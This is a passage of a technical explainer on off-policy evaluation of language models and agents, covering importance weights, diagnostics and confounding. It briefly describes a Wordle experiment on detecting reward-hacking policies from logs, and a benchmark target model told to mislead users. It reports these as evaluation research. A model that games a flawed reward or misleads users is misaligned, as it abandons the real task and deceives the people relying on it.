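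These calculations assume that the analyst knows every token probability and that none of the required ones is zero. Common settings for generating text break the second assumption by giving some outputs no chance of entering the log. *Top-k sampling* allows only the k most probable tokens at each position. *Top-p sampling* allows only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token.

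Even slight truncation can rule out most long replies. If the new model gives 1% of its probability at each position to tokens that the old system excluded, the old system could have produced only 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%, of the new model's 200-token replies.

Truncation can also make the recorded propensities wrong. After excluding some tokens, the software rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they sum to 1. If the log stores the values from before rescaling, and the allowed tokens had 99% of the original probability at each position, each stored value is 1% too low. The weight of a 200-token reply is then about 7.5 times too large. A log should therefore store the probabilities from after temperature and truncation.

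Even a complete log supplies only one of the two probabilities in each ratio, the old model's probability of the text it wrote. The analyst also needs the new model's probability of that same text, so the new model's provider must offer a way to score existing text. When Landesberg and Narayan wrote their 2025 paper, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer this for chat models. Among companies hosting open-weight models, they found reliable scoring only at Fireworks AI. They still discarded 39 of 5,000 prompts because of scoring failures or missing probabilities.

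Without token probabilities, an analyst can train a classifier to distinguish the two models' outputs and convert its predictions into approximate weights. When Xiang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4 as the target, the IPS estimates of GPT-4's win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, were off by 0.41 on average.

Probabilities computed afterwards can also differ from those the model used when it wrote the reply. One cause is tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. The same word can often be split in more than one way, so an analyst who has only the text may compute the probability of a token sequence that the model never produced.

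Numerical differences also make importance weights fragile. Reinforcement learning for language models often uses one program to generate text and another to compute the updates. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load the same model. They use different low-level routines and numerical precision, and they add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports cases where even the most probable token changed.

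Errors of this kind compound across tokens, as the ratios do. Random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each token's log-probability would reduce the ESS of a log of 200-token replies to 61% of the log's size, even if the two models were identical. The loss can be larger in practice, and Landesberg and Narayan found an ESS of 26% when they compared a model with itself.

A team that controls both programs can fix the numerical problem. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) describes routines that make both programs perform the calculations in the same order. In a test on the open-weight model Qwen3-8B, the two programs then gave exactly the same probability for every token. A customer who has access only to a commercial interface can't use this fix.

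### Agents that act over many steps

An agent's run alternates between actions, such as a search or a command, and results from its tools. The probabilities of the tool results cancel out of the weight, as those of prompts and grades do, provided that the tools behave the same way for both agents. What remains is a product over the agent's T actions:

w = ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T

Here ρ_t is the new agent's probability of taking action t, given everything before it, divided by the old agent's probability of taking the same action. If a search engine has changed since the logging period, the probabilities of its results no longer cancel, and the weight is wrong.

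*Whole-run weighting* multiplies the total grade of a run by this entire product. *Per-step weighting* applies when the agent earns separate grades along the way. It multiplies the grade at step t only by the ratios up to that step:

whole-run = (1/n) Σᵢ (ρ₁ × … × ρ_T) × (g₁ + … + g_T)

per-step = (1/n) Σᵢ Σ_t (ρ₁ × … × ρ_t) × g_t

Later actions cannot change an earlier grade, so including their ratios in that grade's weight only adds noise. Per-step weighting leaves those ratios out. Both per-step and whole-run weighting are unbiased when the probabilities are right and support holds. Suppose a run has 20 actions of 10 tokens each, with the same token ratios as before. For a grade at step 5, a log of 10,000 runs then has an ESS of about 1,350 with per-step weighting, compared with three with whole-run weighting. But if the only grade is whether the agent completed the task at the end, the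 two methods are the same.

Using only the ratio for the current step would keep the weights small, but it wouldn't correct for how the agent reached that step. Suppose an old coding agent opens the right file 50% of the time and a new one does so 90% of the time. Both fix the bug in 80% of the runs where they open the right file, and never otherwise, so their true success rates are 0.40 and 0.72. Because the two agents behave identically at the fixing step, a weight based on that step alone is always 1, and the estimate for the new agent is 0.40 instead of 0.72. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same trade-off in training language models, where weights for whole sequences are unbiased and weights for single tokens are biased but less variable.

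The software around an agent can make even one step's probability hard to calculate. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. An agent wrote "go to garbagecan 1.", which was not allowed because it was already there. The software looked for the allowed command with the most words in common, found a tie, and executed the first one on its list, "go to cabinet 1". The correct propensity for that action is the total probability of all the texts that the software would have turned into that command. Nobody can list all those texts, so the researchers used the model's probability of the executed command instead.

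### Evaluating an agent in a learned simulator

An analyst can avoid importance weights by training a *world model* on logged runs to simulate the agent's environment. The model predicts what the agent will see after each action and what grade it will receive. The new agent then acts in the simulation, and the average predicted grade estimates its policy value. This is a form of the direct method.

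*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* builds such a simulator with a *diffusion model*, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a realistic output. Each simulated step works as follows:

1. An adapter converts the current state of the simulation, a list of 64 numbers, into a form the agent can read.
2. The agent writes an action, and the software maps it to a permitted command.
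3. The diffusion model produces the next state from the history and the action, removing noise in 50 rounds.
4. Other parts of the model predict the grade and whether the run has ended.

A language model could instead write each simulated observation token by token, but an early mistake would then affect the rest of the observation. The diffusion model produces the whole observation at once, though errors can still build up from one step to the next.

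The simulator also steers its results toward states that fit the action the agent has just taken, and toward states from which the new agent would assign high probability to its own later actions. The adapter and the steering both rely on the new agent's internal calculations, so the method needs access to that agent's model weights.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld and three other simulated environments, covering question answering, science experiments and online shopping. They created progressively worse versions of each new agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They measured how well each method ranked these versions, using a correlation that is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse.

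At the 50% level, the weighting methods' log-weights reached ±35, so a single run's weight could be as large as e³⁵, or about 10¹⁵. Some doubly robust estimates were around 6 × 10²⁰ in an environment where grades cannot exceed 1. Across six comparisons, the world model's rank correlation averaged 0.82, compared with 0.48 for SNIPS, −0.15 for the doubly robust estimator and −0.61 for IPS. SNIPS matched or beat the world model in three of them, but the paper attributes its high scores to ties created when the computer rounded tiny weights to zero.

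These results are less conclusive than they look from the averages. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, and one of the world model's correlations had a 95% confidence interval from −0.91 to 1.00. Correlations also varied between simulation runs, ranging from −0.50 to 1.00 across random seeds in one ALFWorld comparison.

The estimated scores themselves were far too high:

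| Environment | True score of the new agent | Estimate | True score with only random actions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (question answering) | 0.165 | 0.508 | 0.065 | 0.364 |
| ScienceWorld (experiments) | 0.141 | 0.589 | 0.016 | 0.478 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.250 | 0.792 | 0.000 | 0.778 |
| WebShop (shopping) | 0.073 | 0.484 | 0.032 | 0.458 |

In ALFWorld, the simulator gave a score of 0.778 to an agent that acted at random and never completed a task. Such a score would badly mislead a team deciding whether its agent succeeds often enough to release.

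Several design choices could have raised the estimates, though the paper doesn't measure their separate effects. During training, the researchers showed the simulator each successful run five times as often as each failed one. They also scored each simulated run by its highest predicted grade at any step.

The steering also adds bias, because it makes the simulated web page depend on what the agent is likely to click next, unlike a real page. The formula behind the steering multiplies the probability of a logged run by the new agent's probabilities without dividing by the old agent's. In the chatbot example, this would give short and long answers equal shares, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9, and the estimate would be 0.70 instead of 0.78. The formula would therefore be wrong even with a perfect model of the logged runs. But steering towards the agent's later actions helped with ranking,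 and without it the correlation in WebShop fell from 0.90 to 0.30.

The researchers found that the usual training check, a simulator's prediction error on held-out logged runs, had no consistent relationship with the accuracy of the simulator's estimates for new agents.

### An earlier approach using human preferences

Before this work on agents, *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applied off-policy evaluation to people's rankings of language-model replies. The old model produces an ordered list of K replies to a prompt, and a person reorders them by preference. The grade is 1 if the model's first reply is also the person's favourite, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate how often a new model would put the person's favourite first.

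The paper adapts the direct method, IPS and the doubly robust estimator to these lists. In its model of human choice, a person's favourite depends on which replies are in the list but not on their order, and the paper uses this to reduce the variance of IPS.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, A and B, and the list always contains both. The old model puts B first 10% of the time, the new one does so 90% of the time, and the person prefers B. Ordinary IPS gives a record a value of 9 when the old model put B first and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.9. The set of replies is the same under both models, so the improved method gives it a weight of 1. The method then directly uses the new model's 90% chance of putting B first, so every record contributes 0.9.

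In simulations with seven possible replies per prompt, ordinary IPS performed worst when the lists contained all seven, because they could then appear in 5,040 orders. A doubly robust version of the improved method performed best. For real language models, the paper proposes considering only the most frequent replies to each prompt and rescaling their probabilities, which makes the calculation possible but leaves out all other replies. According to Xiang and colleagues, later studies mostly used related estimators to train models, not to evaluate them. Their method estimates the quality of individual replies and compares them by meaning instead of exact wording.

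### Where weighting still works

Landesberg and Narayan conclude that importance weighting may still work for short outputs, for choices among tools, and for nearly identical models. The calculations above suggest why. With the same token ratios, a log of 10-token outputs has an ESS equal to 67% of its size, and the ESS can be higher still for a system that returns one of a few labels.

Suppose an old agent calls four tools with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a new one calls each 25% of the time. If the same model writes the rest of the reply in the same way, its token probabilities cancel and only the tool choice affects the weight. The ESS is then 77% of the number of logged runs. After five such choices in a row, it falls to 27%, which is still usable with a few thousand runs.

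Importance weights can be manageable even for long replies if the two models are nearly identical. If the log-ratio of each token has a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2, a log of 200-token replies has an ESS of 92%. But numerical errors can easily be larger than these small differences. The team therefore needs to store the original token sequence and its probabilities when the old model generates the reply, then score the same sequence under the new model with matching software.

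## What can the importance weights themselves reveal, and what do they miss?

Analysts can compute importance weights without the grades. Before trusting an estimate, they can check the weights for signs that the log has too little relevant data or that the recorded probabilities are wrong. They usually look at the average weight, the effective sample size (ESS), the largest weight and the shape of the weights' upper tail.

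Each check catches some faults and misses others. The table shows the results of three checks on five versions of the chatbot's log. In every row, the new version of the chatbot gives long answers 90% of the time and has a true value of 0.78.

| Log of 1,000 records | Average weight | ESS | Largest weight as a share of the total | SNIPS estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound log, 10% long answers | 1.00 | 123 | 0.9% | 0.78 |
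| Wrong propensities: 20% long answers, recorded as 10% | 1.89 | 220 | 0.5% | 0.79 |
| Missing support: the old version never gave long answers | 0.10 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.60 |
| Weak overlap: a 0.1% chance of a long answer, and one in the log | 1.00 | 1.2 | 90% | 0.96 or 0.06 |
| Sound log, weights capped at 3 | 0.40 | 176 | 0.8% | 0.75 |

The effective sample size (ESS) is highest for the log with no information about long answers, and the average weight is exactly 1.00, the ideal value, for a log in which one record determines the estimate.

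### The average weight and wrongly recorded propensities

If support holds and the propensities are correct, the average weight has an expected value of 1 for any target policy:

w̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ

In the second row of the table, the old chatbot gave long answers 20% of the time, but the log recorded their probability as 0.1. A typical log of 1,000 answers holds 200 long ones, 160 of them good, and 800 short ones, 480 of them good. Each long answer gets a weight of 0.9/0.1 = 9 instead of 4.5, and each short one gets 1/9 instead of 1/8.

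IPS = (160 × 9 + 480 × 1/9) / 1,000 = 1.49

w̄ = (200 × 9 + 800 × 1/9) / 1,000 = 1.89

SNIPS = 1.49 / 1.89 = 0.79

The IPS estimate of 1.49 is impossible because the highest grade is 1, so an analyst who used IPS would notice the problem. The average weight is another sign of it, at about eight standard errors above 1. But SNIPS divides by the average weight and returns 0.79, which looks plausible.

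That estimate is nearly right because this target policy mostly gives long answers, so almost all of the total weight is too large by the same factor, and the division cancels that factor. For a version that gives long answers half the time, SNIPS would return 0.74 from the same log, but the true value is 0.70. A team that reports SNIPS should therefore also report the average weight.

London and Joachims (2022) turned this check into a formal test in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*. A control variate is a quantity whose expected value is known in advance. Here it is the importance weight, whose expected value is 1. The test computes a confidence interval for the average weight and flags a problem if the interval excludes 1. It needs only the recorded propensities of the outputs in the log, which is useful because teams often cannot rebuild an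 old system.

London and Joachims worked at Amazon Music, and their main example of wrong propensities comes from a music service. A model picks a song and records the probability of its choice. Other software then blocks some choices, for example to keep explicit songs from children or to avoid playing the same artist twice in a row. The log still holds the model's probabilities, which no longer match the chances of each song being played.

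When the recorded propensities are wrong, the expected average weight is

E(w̄) = E( true propensity / recorded propensity ), with y drawn from π(y|x)

Whether the weights reveal a given fault depends on the target policy. If the target matches the recorded propensities, every weight is 1, whatever the true propensities were. In the faulty chatbot log, a target that gave long answers 10% of the time would have an average weight of exactly 1. IPS would return 0.64, although the target's true value is 0.62.

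For this reason, London and Joachims run the test with artificial target policies instead of the one the team wants to evaluate. One of them chooses uniformly among all possible outputs. Its expected average weight equals the share of outputs that the old system could give, so missing support always pushes it below 1. Another always picks the same output, a, and the analyst repeats the test for each possible a:

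w̄ₐ = (1/n) × (sum of 1/propensity over the records whose output is a)

Suppose a filter on the chatbot blocks long answers for half of the users, but the log still records probabilities of 0.1 for long answers and 0.9 for short ones. Only 5% of the answers are then long. The average weight is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 for "always long" and 0.95/0.9 = 1.06 for "always short". The uniform policy's average weight is the mean of these two, 0.78, which is a weaker signal of the problem than 0.5 and doesn't show which output the filter removed.

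Errors in the recorded propensities can cancel completely in the average importance weight for the uniform policy. In an example from the paper, a system has three possible outputs with recorded propensities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and true ones of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8. The ratios of true to recorded propensity are 0.5, 1.5 and 1, which average 1. If graders never approved the first output, approved the second 90% of the time and the third 60%, IPS would give the uniform policy a value of 0.65 instead of 0.50. Testing each output separately would reveal the errors.

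Testing each output separately raises more false alarms, because each output adds another test that can fail by chance. In simulations with ten outputs and 100,000 records, the separate tests raised more false alarms than the uniform test but were more sensitive to real faults. Both methods almost always detected the fault when the rarest output was missing for 10% or more of the contexts, and missed it more often below that.

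The test can also give a false alarm when the target policy was trained on the same log. Training may make the policy more likely to produce the logged outputs that happened to receive good grades, which can raise the average weight far above 1 even though nothing is wrong with the log.

For generated text, the average weight is often too noisy to be useful. In the earlier example of 200-token replies, its standard error is about 0.55 in a log of 10,000 records even if every probability is right, so an average of 0.5 or 1.5 would be weak evidence of an error. An analyst also can't run a separate test for every possible reply.

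The same identity holds for single tokens, however, so the ratio r_t of the two models' token probabilities has an expected value of 1 given the text so far. In the earlier example, the log saved token probabilities from before truncation, which made each one 1% too low. The token ratios would then average 1.01 if the new model used only tokens that the old one allowed. Across two million logged tokens, the standard error would be about 0.00014, so the fault would be easy to detect. Whole-reply weights may still be unusable when the token-level average is near 1, because small random errors can cancel in the average and still compound within each reply.

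### How concentrated are the weights?

The ESS can be written in terms of the weights' average and standard deviation:

ESS/n = 1 / (1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their average

The ESS depends only on this ratio, so doubling every weight doesn't change it. In the log with wrong propensities, the ESS is 220, and with correct weights it would have been 246. An analyst who expected 123 would see no cause for concern in either number.

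The ESS also depends entirely on the outputs in the log. If the old chatbot has a 0.1% chance of giving a long answer and the log contains none, all the weights are equal and the ESS is 1,000. One long answer would reduce it to 1.2. An analyst therefore also needs the average weight to detect the missing long answers, since it is only 0.10 in a log without them.

The largest weight's share of the total is simpler to interpret:

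share = max wᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The largest share of the total weight held by any one record shows whether that record decides the estimate. If it does, the analyst can read the record and check its probabilities. The ESS must lie between 1/share and 1/share², so if one record holds half of the total weight, the ESS is at most 4, however large the log. A small largest share doesn't guarantee a good ESS, because a few dozen heavy records can together dominate a log of 10,000. Like the ESS, the share can't detect outputs that never entered the log.

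### The tail of the weights

A log with no extreme weights may still be likely to produce one as it grows. To judge this risk, analysts fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. The larger its shape parameter, k, the more slowly the probability of large weights falls as their size increases. When k is positive, the probability that a weight exceeds a large value w is roughly proportional to w^(−1/k).

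*BayesTime* (2020), a paper on medical and other data collected over time, explains what k implies. When k is below 1/2, the weights have a finite variance and estimates converge at the usual rate. When k is between 1/2 and 1, the variance is infinite but the average still exists, so estimates converge more slowly. When k is above 1, the average does not exist either.

*Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) turned the estimated value, written k̂, into a practical diagnostic:

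| Estimated k̂ | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Very stable estimates, even with raw weights |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | Finite variance, but errors with raw weights grow as k̂ nears 1/2 |
| 1/2 to 0.7 | Usable results after smoothing |
| Above 0.7 | Impractically slow convergence and unreliable error estimates |

Smoothing replaces the largest weights with values from the fitted curve, as *Importance Sampling Methods for Bayesian Inference with Partitioned Data* (2022) explains. This limits extreme weights without an arbitrary cap.

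In the 200-token example, the log-weights are normally distributed, so the weights have finite variance and the theoretical k is 0. But the largest 1% of the weights thin out as slowly as they would with a k of about 0.96, so a high k̂ is a correct warning against using them. The corresponding figure is about 0.2 for 10-token replies, 0.5 for 50 tokens and 1.5 for 500. The average of correct weights is never more than 1, so a value above 1 cannot describe their full distribution. It means that the log is too small to show where the tail ends, or that the probabilities are wrong.

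The tail index k̂ depends only on the weights, but the estimate's error also depends on the grades. If every output had the same grade, SNIPS would be exact however extreme the weights were. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* therefore recommends also computing k̂ for the product of weight and grade. Neither version can detect that a kind of output is missing from the log, and capping the weights before computing k̂ hides a heavy tail.

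### Does the log contain what the new system typically says?

Landesberg and Narayan propose a measure that examines the logged texts instead of the spread of the weights. They call it *target-typicality coverage*, or TTC. It starts from the average surprise per token of a reply under the new model:

s(x,y) = −(1/T) log π(y|x), for a reply of T tokens

The analyst has the new model answer the prompts, computes s for each reply, and finds the cut-off that 90% of these values fall below. Replies with s below the cut-off count as typical of the new model. TTC is the share of logged replies that fall below it. Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logged data alone if TTC is less than 0.70.

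In the chatbot example, long answers are the typical ones because they make up 90% of the new version's output. They make up 10% of the log, so TTC is 0.10.

To explain why low coverage matters, the paper derives a lower bound on the standard error of IPS. Let α be the share of the new system's outputs that are typical (0.9 by design), β the share of logged outputs that are (TTC), and σ the smallest standard deviation of the grade for any typical output. Then

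standard error ≥ σ × α / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

The term χ² measures how differently the two systems distribute probability among the typical outputs. It is zero when they distribute it in the same proportions.

For the chatbot, σ is 0.4, the standard deviation of a grade that is 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. There is only one kind of typical output, so χ² is zero and the bound is 0.4 × 0.9/√100 = 0.036. The 0.4/√100 is the standard error of the average grade for the 100 long answers in the log, and the 0.9 is there because long answers determine nine tenths of the new version's value. SNIPS has a standard error of 0.036, about as low as the bound allows, compared with 0.077 for plain IPS.

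The bound applies to the true importance weights. An analyst can get below it by changing the weights and accepting bias, as happened when the chatbot's weights were capped at 3. The bound also falls to zero if the same output always gets the same grade, as with code that either passes a fixed set of tests or doesn't. Missing outputs are just as damaging in that case, but the formula doesn't include that damage.

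TTC can also miss gaps in the log's coverage, because it counts a reply as typical if the new model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose a team logs a model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token, and wants to know how the same model would do at a higher temperature. Nearly every logged reply would count as typical, so TTC could approach 100% even though the log would have only one distinct reply per prompt and no support for any others.

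### The Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan tested these ideas on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people talk to anonymous language models. Five systems answered every prompt. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, with a standard system prompt. The four targets were an identical copy, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version of the 70B model told to confuse and mislead users.

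GPT-5 supplied the reference grade for each reply, and a much cheaper model, GPT-4.1 nano, acted as the judge. The researchers compared 13 estimators across five log sizes, five shares of replies with reference grades, and 50 random seeds, for 16,250 runs in total. They measured how often an estimator ranked a pair of systems correctly, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

SNIPS with the raw weights ranked 38% of pairs correctly. Stabilising the weights raised the ESS from under 1% of the log to over 80% for the three systems that differed from the logging model, but ranking accuracy rose only to 47%. The direct method, which used fresh replies and calibrated judge scores, reached 94%.

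The table shows the diagnostics for each target. The paper reports the tail as 1/k, converted here to k.

| Target system | Raw ESS | Stabilised ESS | Tail index k, raw weights | TTC | Standard-error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 0.9 | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Same model, different prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 1.8 | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 3.1 | 19.0% | 23.8 |
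| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 7.7 | 25.6% | 37.6 |

Landesberg and Narayan conclude that a high ESS is necessary but not sufficient, and that low coverage explains the failure. The high ESS may have a simpler explanation, which is how they stabilised the weights. Their method replaces the raw weights with step functions of the judge's score, each of which can only rise or only fall as the score increases. It then mixes these functions with a constant weight of 1, choosing the mixture with the least variance. Finally, by default, it shrinks the weights towards 1 until their variance is at most 1. By the formula above, the ESS then cannot be less than 50% of the log, no matter how different the systems are, so a stabilised ESS of 80% is not evidence of overlap.

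Weights close to 1 also limit how much the estimates can differ. If the weights average 1, an estimate can differ from the plain average of the logged grades by at most the standard deviation of the weights times that of the grades. For the differently prompted model, an ESS of 95.4% means the weights had a standard deviation of 0.22, so the estimate could be at most 0.22 standard deviations of the grades away from the old system's average. Even for the deliberately unhelpful system, the limit was 0.43.

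This would explain why stabilised IPS had a typical error of only 0.025, about as good as the direct method's, but ranked the systems no better than chance. The error figures leave out the unhelpful system, and the others had similar true scores. An estimator that returned roughly the logged average for each of them would have a small error but could not rank them.

Coverage as measured by TTC also accounts for only part of the standard-error factors. The coverage term in the bound, α/√β, is 1.3 for the differently prompted model, 2.1 for the larger one and 1.8 for the unhelpful one. The reported factors range from 24 to 61, so most of each must come from the mismatch term, √(1 + χ²). TTC also doesn't rank the systems correctly by this factor, since the differently prompted model had the best coverage of the three but the worst factor.

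The benchmark gives little support for 0.70 as the exact threshold, because any value between 0.50 and 0.79 would have separated the identical copy from the other systems. Landesberg and Narayan chose 0.70 for logs of about 5,000 prompts and differences of about 0.02 between systems, and they advise deriving a separate threshold for other settings.

### How much of the failure came from faulty probabilities?

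The identical copy should have had an ESS of 100%, because its weights should all have been 1. Its actual ESS of 26% means that the hosting service assigned noticeably different probabilities to the same text on different occasions. If the errors in the log-weights were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 1.2, so a typical error would multiply or divide a weight by about three. The copy's raw weights would fail two of the paper's own checks, which require an ESS of at least 30% and a k of at most 0.5.

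TTC was affected too. By definition, 90% of a model's own replies are typical of it, so an identical copy should have a TTC of about 90%, but in the benchmark it was 79.6%. With nearly 5,000 prompts, chance can explain a gap of about one percentage point but not ten. TTC uses the same kind of scoring, so it is not an independent check on the recorded probabilities.

But faulty probabilities were only part of the problem. The raw ESS was about 40 times higher for the identical copy than for the other systems, so the probabilities did capture real differences between models. Landesberg and Narayan also showed that weak overlap alone can ruin IPS estimates, using a simulation with exact probabilities and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens. For medium and large differences between the policies, TTC fell from above 0.8 for 25-token sequences to below 0.01 for 400-token ones. The typical error of IPS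 grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while that of the direct method stayed near 0.01.

Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot cleanly separate the two causes. They argue that if faulty probabilities were the only problem, stabilising the weights should have improved the rankings more. That argument is weak, because stabilisation pulls the weights towards 1 without recovering their correct values. A rerun with exact probabilities for the same models would settle the question, and the matched numerical routines described earlier make this feasible for open-weight models.

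A team can look for scoring faults before computing any estimate. Landesberg and Narayan recommend sending the same text to the scoring service several times and requiring identical answers. They also check that the log-probability of the prompt and reply together equals the sum of the log-probabilities of the two parts. Scoring the old model against itself is another simple test, as their benchmark demonstrates. All these checks can miss a fault that is the same every time, such as a wrong chat template that shifts both sets of probabilities equally.

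### Does a low ESS mean that a system is worse?

In principle, the weights could reveal a problem with the new system. A model that has learned to exploit a flaw in its training reward (*reward hacking*) might behave so differently from the old one that its ESS falls sharply. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a small 2026 experiment, tested this idea.

In Wordle, a player has six guesses to find a secret word. After each guess, green marks a correct letter in the right place, and yellow marks a correct letter in the wrong place. The experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model, and a closed list of 156 words. The list is short enough to calculate every probability exactly, which removes the main uncertainty in the Arena results.

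The log contained 2,000 games by a competent player that chose a random word 15% of the time, so every word had some chance of appearing. The score to be estimated was deliberately flawed and rewarded yellow letters more than green ones. A separate measure of real skill gave more credit for solving the puzzle in fewer guesses. A policy counted as a reward hacker if its flawed score went up and its real skill went down. Before seeing the results, the experimenter decided to treat an estimate as unreliable if the ESS was below 5% of the log.

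The estimates below use SNIPS on whole games:

| Target policy | Real skill | ESS, share of log | Largest weight | Estimated score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | About the same | 0.64 | 7 | 0.397 | 0.385–0.401 |
| Trained on a flawed score, but not a hacker | About the same | 0.48 | 29 | 0.396 | 0.382 |
| Degraded | Worse | 0.12 | 42 | 0.365 | 0.355 |
| Genuine improvement | Much better | 0.03 | 169 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
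| Mild hacker | Worse | 0.00 | 2,041 | 0.321 | 0.443 |
| Hacker that solves more games | Slightly worse | 0.00 | 64 | 0.507 | 0.524 |
| Severe hacker | Much worse | 0.00 | 223 | 0.525 | 0.525 |

With exact probabilities and an ESS of 0.12 or more, the estimates were within about 0.015 of the truth. All three hackers had an ESS that rounded to zero. But the best player in the table also failed the check, with an ESS of 0.03, so a team that rejected every candidate with a low ESS would have rejected a real improvement. The degraded player passed. A low ESS means the candidate is far from the logging policy, which doesn't show that it is harmful.

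Two of the four estimates that the check marked as unreliable were correct to three decimal places. The check is still worth heeding, because an ESS near zero means that a few games determined the estimate, and the same method was off by 0.12 for the mild hacker.

The reported results don't include the average weight, which should be close to 1, but they also let us calculate an upper limit for it. The total weight is at most the ESS times the largest weight. For the hacker that solved more games, the ESS rounds to 0.00 as a fraction of the 2,000 games, which means fewer than 10 effective games, and the largest weight was 64. The total weight was therefore below 640, and the average was below 0.32. The log was missing most of what this policy would do, even though every word had some chance of appearing in it.

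The experimenter then tested whether any diagnostic could distinguish a hacking policy from a harmless one about as far from the logging policy. To create this comparison policy, they lowered the temperature of the harmless variation until its weights had nearly the same variance as those of the hacker that solved more games. They computed six diagnostics on 20 subsets of the log: the ESS, the entropy of the weights (another measure of how evenly they are spread), the share held by the top 1%, the largest weight, the variance and the SNIPS estimate.

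The ESS, the entropy and the top-1% share separated the two policies perfectly. But a diagnostic counted as specific to hacking only if it also tracked the estimated gap between flawed score and real skill clearly more closely than it tracked the variance of the weights. None of the six met this condition. The ESS came closest, with a correlation of 0.44 in absolute value, below the required 0.50. Even this result is doubtful, because the experimenter estimated the gap with the same unstable weights used to calculate the ESS.

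A difference in average weights explains the perfect separation. The ESS depends only on the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their average, so two policies with similar variances can have very different ESS values only if their average weights differ. The hacker's lower average again suggests behaviour that the log barely contains.

A more promising measure was how often each policy chose words that the logging player would pick only through random exploration, with a probability of about 0.001. The share was 0.01 to 0.05 for the harmless and improved policies, 0.12 for the degraded one, and 0.15 or 0.16 for the hackers. This measure distinguishes policies that play familiar words in new proportions from those that play words the logging player avoided. It could therefore miss a hacker that exploits the flaw using familiar words, or wrongly flag a better player that favours unfamiliar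 ones. The experiment included neither case, and the experimenter calls the pattern a candidate signal, not a detector.

The way the hackers were trained may also have exaggerated how much their behaviour differed from the logged behaviour. Seven attempts to produce hacking through reinforcement learning failed, including one with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The experimenter instead trained the hackers to imitate a scripted player that pursued yellow letters. Hacking that emerged gradually during training might stay closer to the old behaviour and keep a higher ESS.

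All the hackers exploited the same flawed score, and the estimates come from one random seed, one logging policy and one model with half a billion parameters. The accurate estimates are also hard to generalise to a language model that writes hundreds of tokens behind a commercial interface, because the games last at most six guesses and the probabilities were exact.

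## What if users chose which model to use?

Many products offer several language models and let users pick one for each task. The log contains each user's choice and the resulting grade. If something outside the log, such as task difficulty, influences both, the comparison is confounded and the better model can look worse.

### A worked reversal

Suppose a log has 1,000 coding tasks, half easy and half hard. Model A succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 60% of the hard ones, while model B succeeds on 85% and 50%. Users believe A is stronger, so they send it 80% of the hard tasks and 20% of the easy ones.

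| Tasks | Sent to A | A's successes | Sent to B | B's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 400 | 340 |
| Hard | 400 | 240 | 100 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 330 (66%) | 500 | 390 (78%) |

B's success rate in the log is 12 points higher, although A is better at both kinds of task. If each model had handled all 1,000 tasks, A would have succeeded on 75% and B on 67.5%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A larger log would produce the same wrong ranking and make it look more precise.

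Weighting fixes the problem if the log records each task's difficulty. The users' choices are the logging policy, and "send every task to A" is the target policy. A's hard tasks have a propensity of 0.8, so each gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25. Its easy tasks have a propensity of 0.2, so each gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. IPS then gives (240 × 1.25 + 90 × 5)/1,000 = 0.75, the correct value.

Without a record of difficulty, the analyst knows only that half of the tasks went to A, so every one of A's tasks gets a weight of 2. IPS gives 330 × 2/1,000 = 0.66. The usual checks on the weights do not reveal the error:

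| Estimate of A's value | Average weight | ESS | Largest weight as a share of the total | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty in the log | 1.00 | 320 | 0.5% | 0.75 |
| Difficulty missing | 1.00 | 500 | 0.2% | 0.66 |

The wrong estimate has the higher effective sample size (ESS) and the smaller maximum weight. Its propensity of 0.5 is too low for hard tasks and too high for easy ones, but it is right on average, so the average weight is exactly 1. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator also return 0.66, since nothing in the log distinguishes A's hard tasks from its easy ones.

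Adjusting for a rough measure of difficulty may not be enough either. If the log's difficulty label is right for 80% of tasks, the adjusted estimates are 68% for A and 75% for B, which is still the wrong order.

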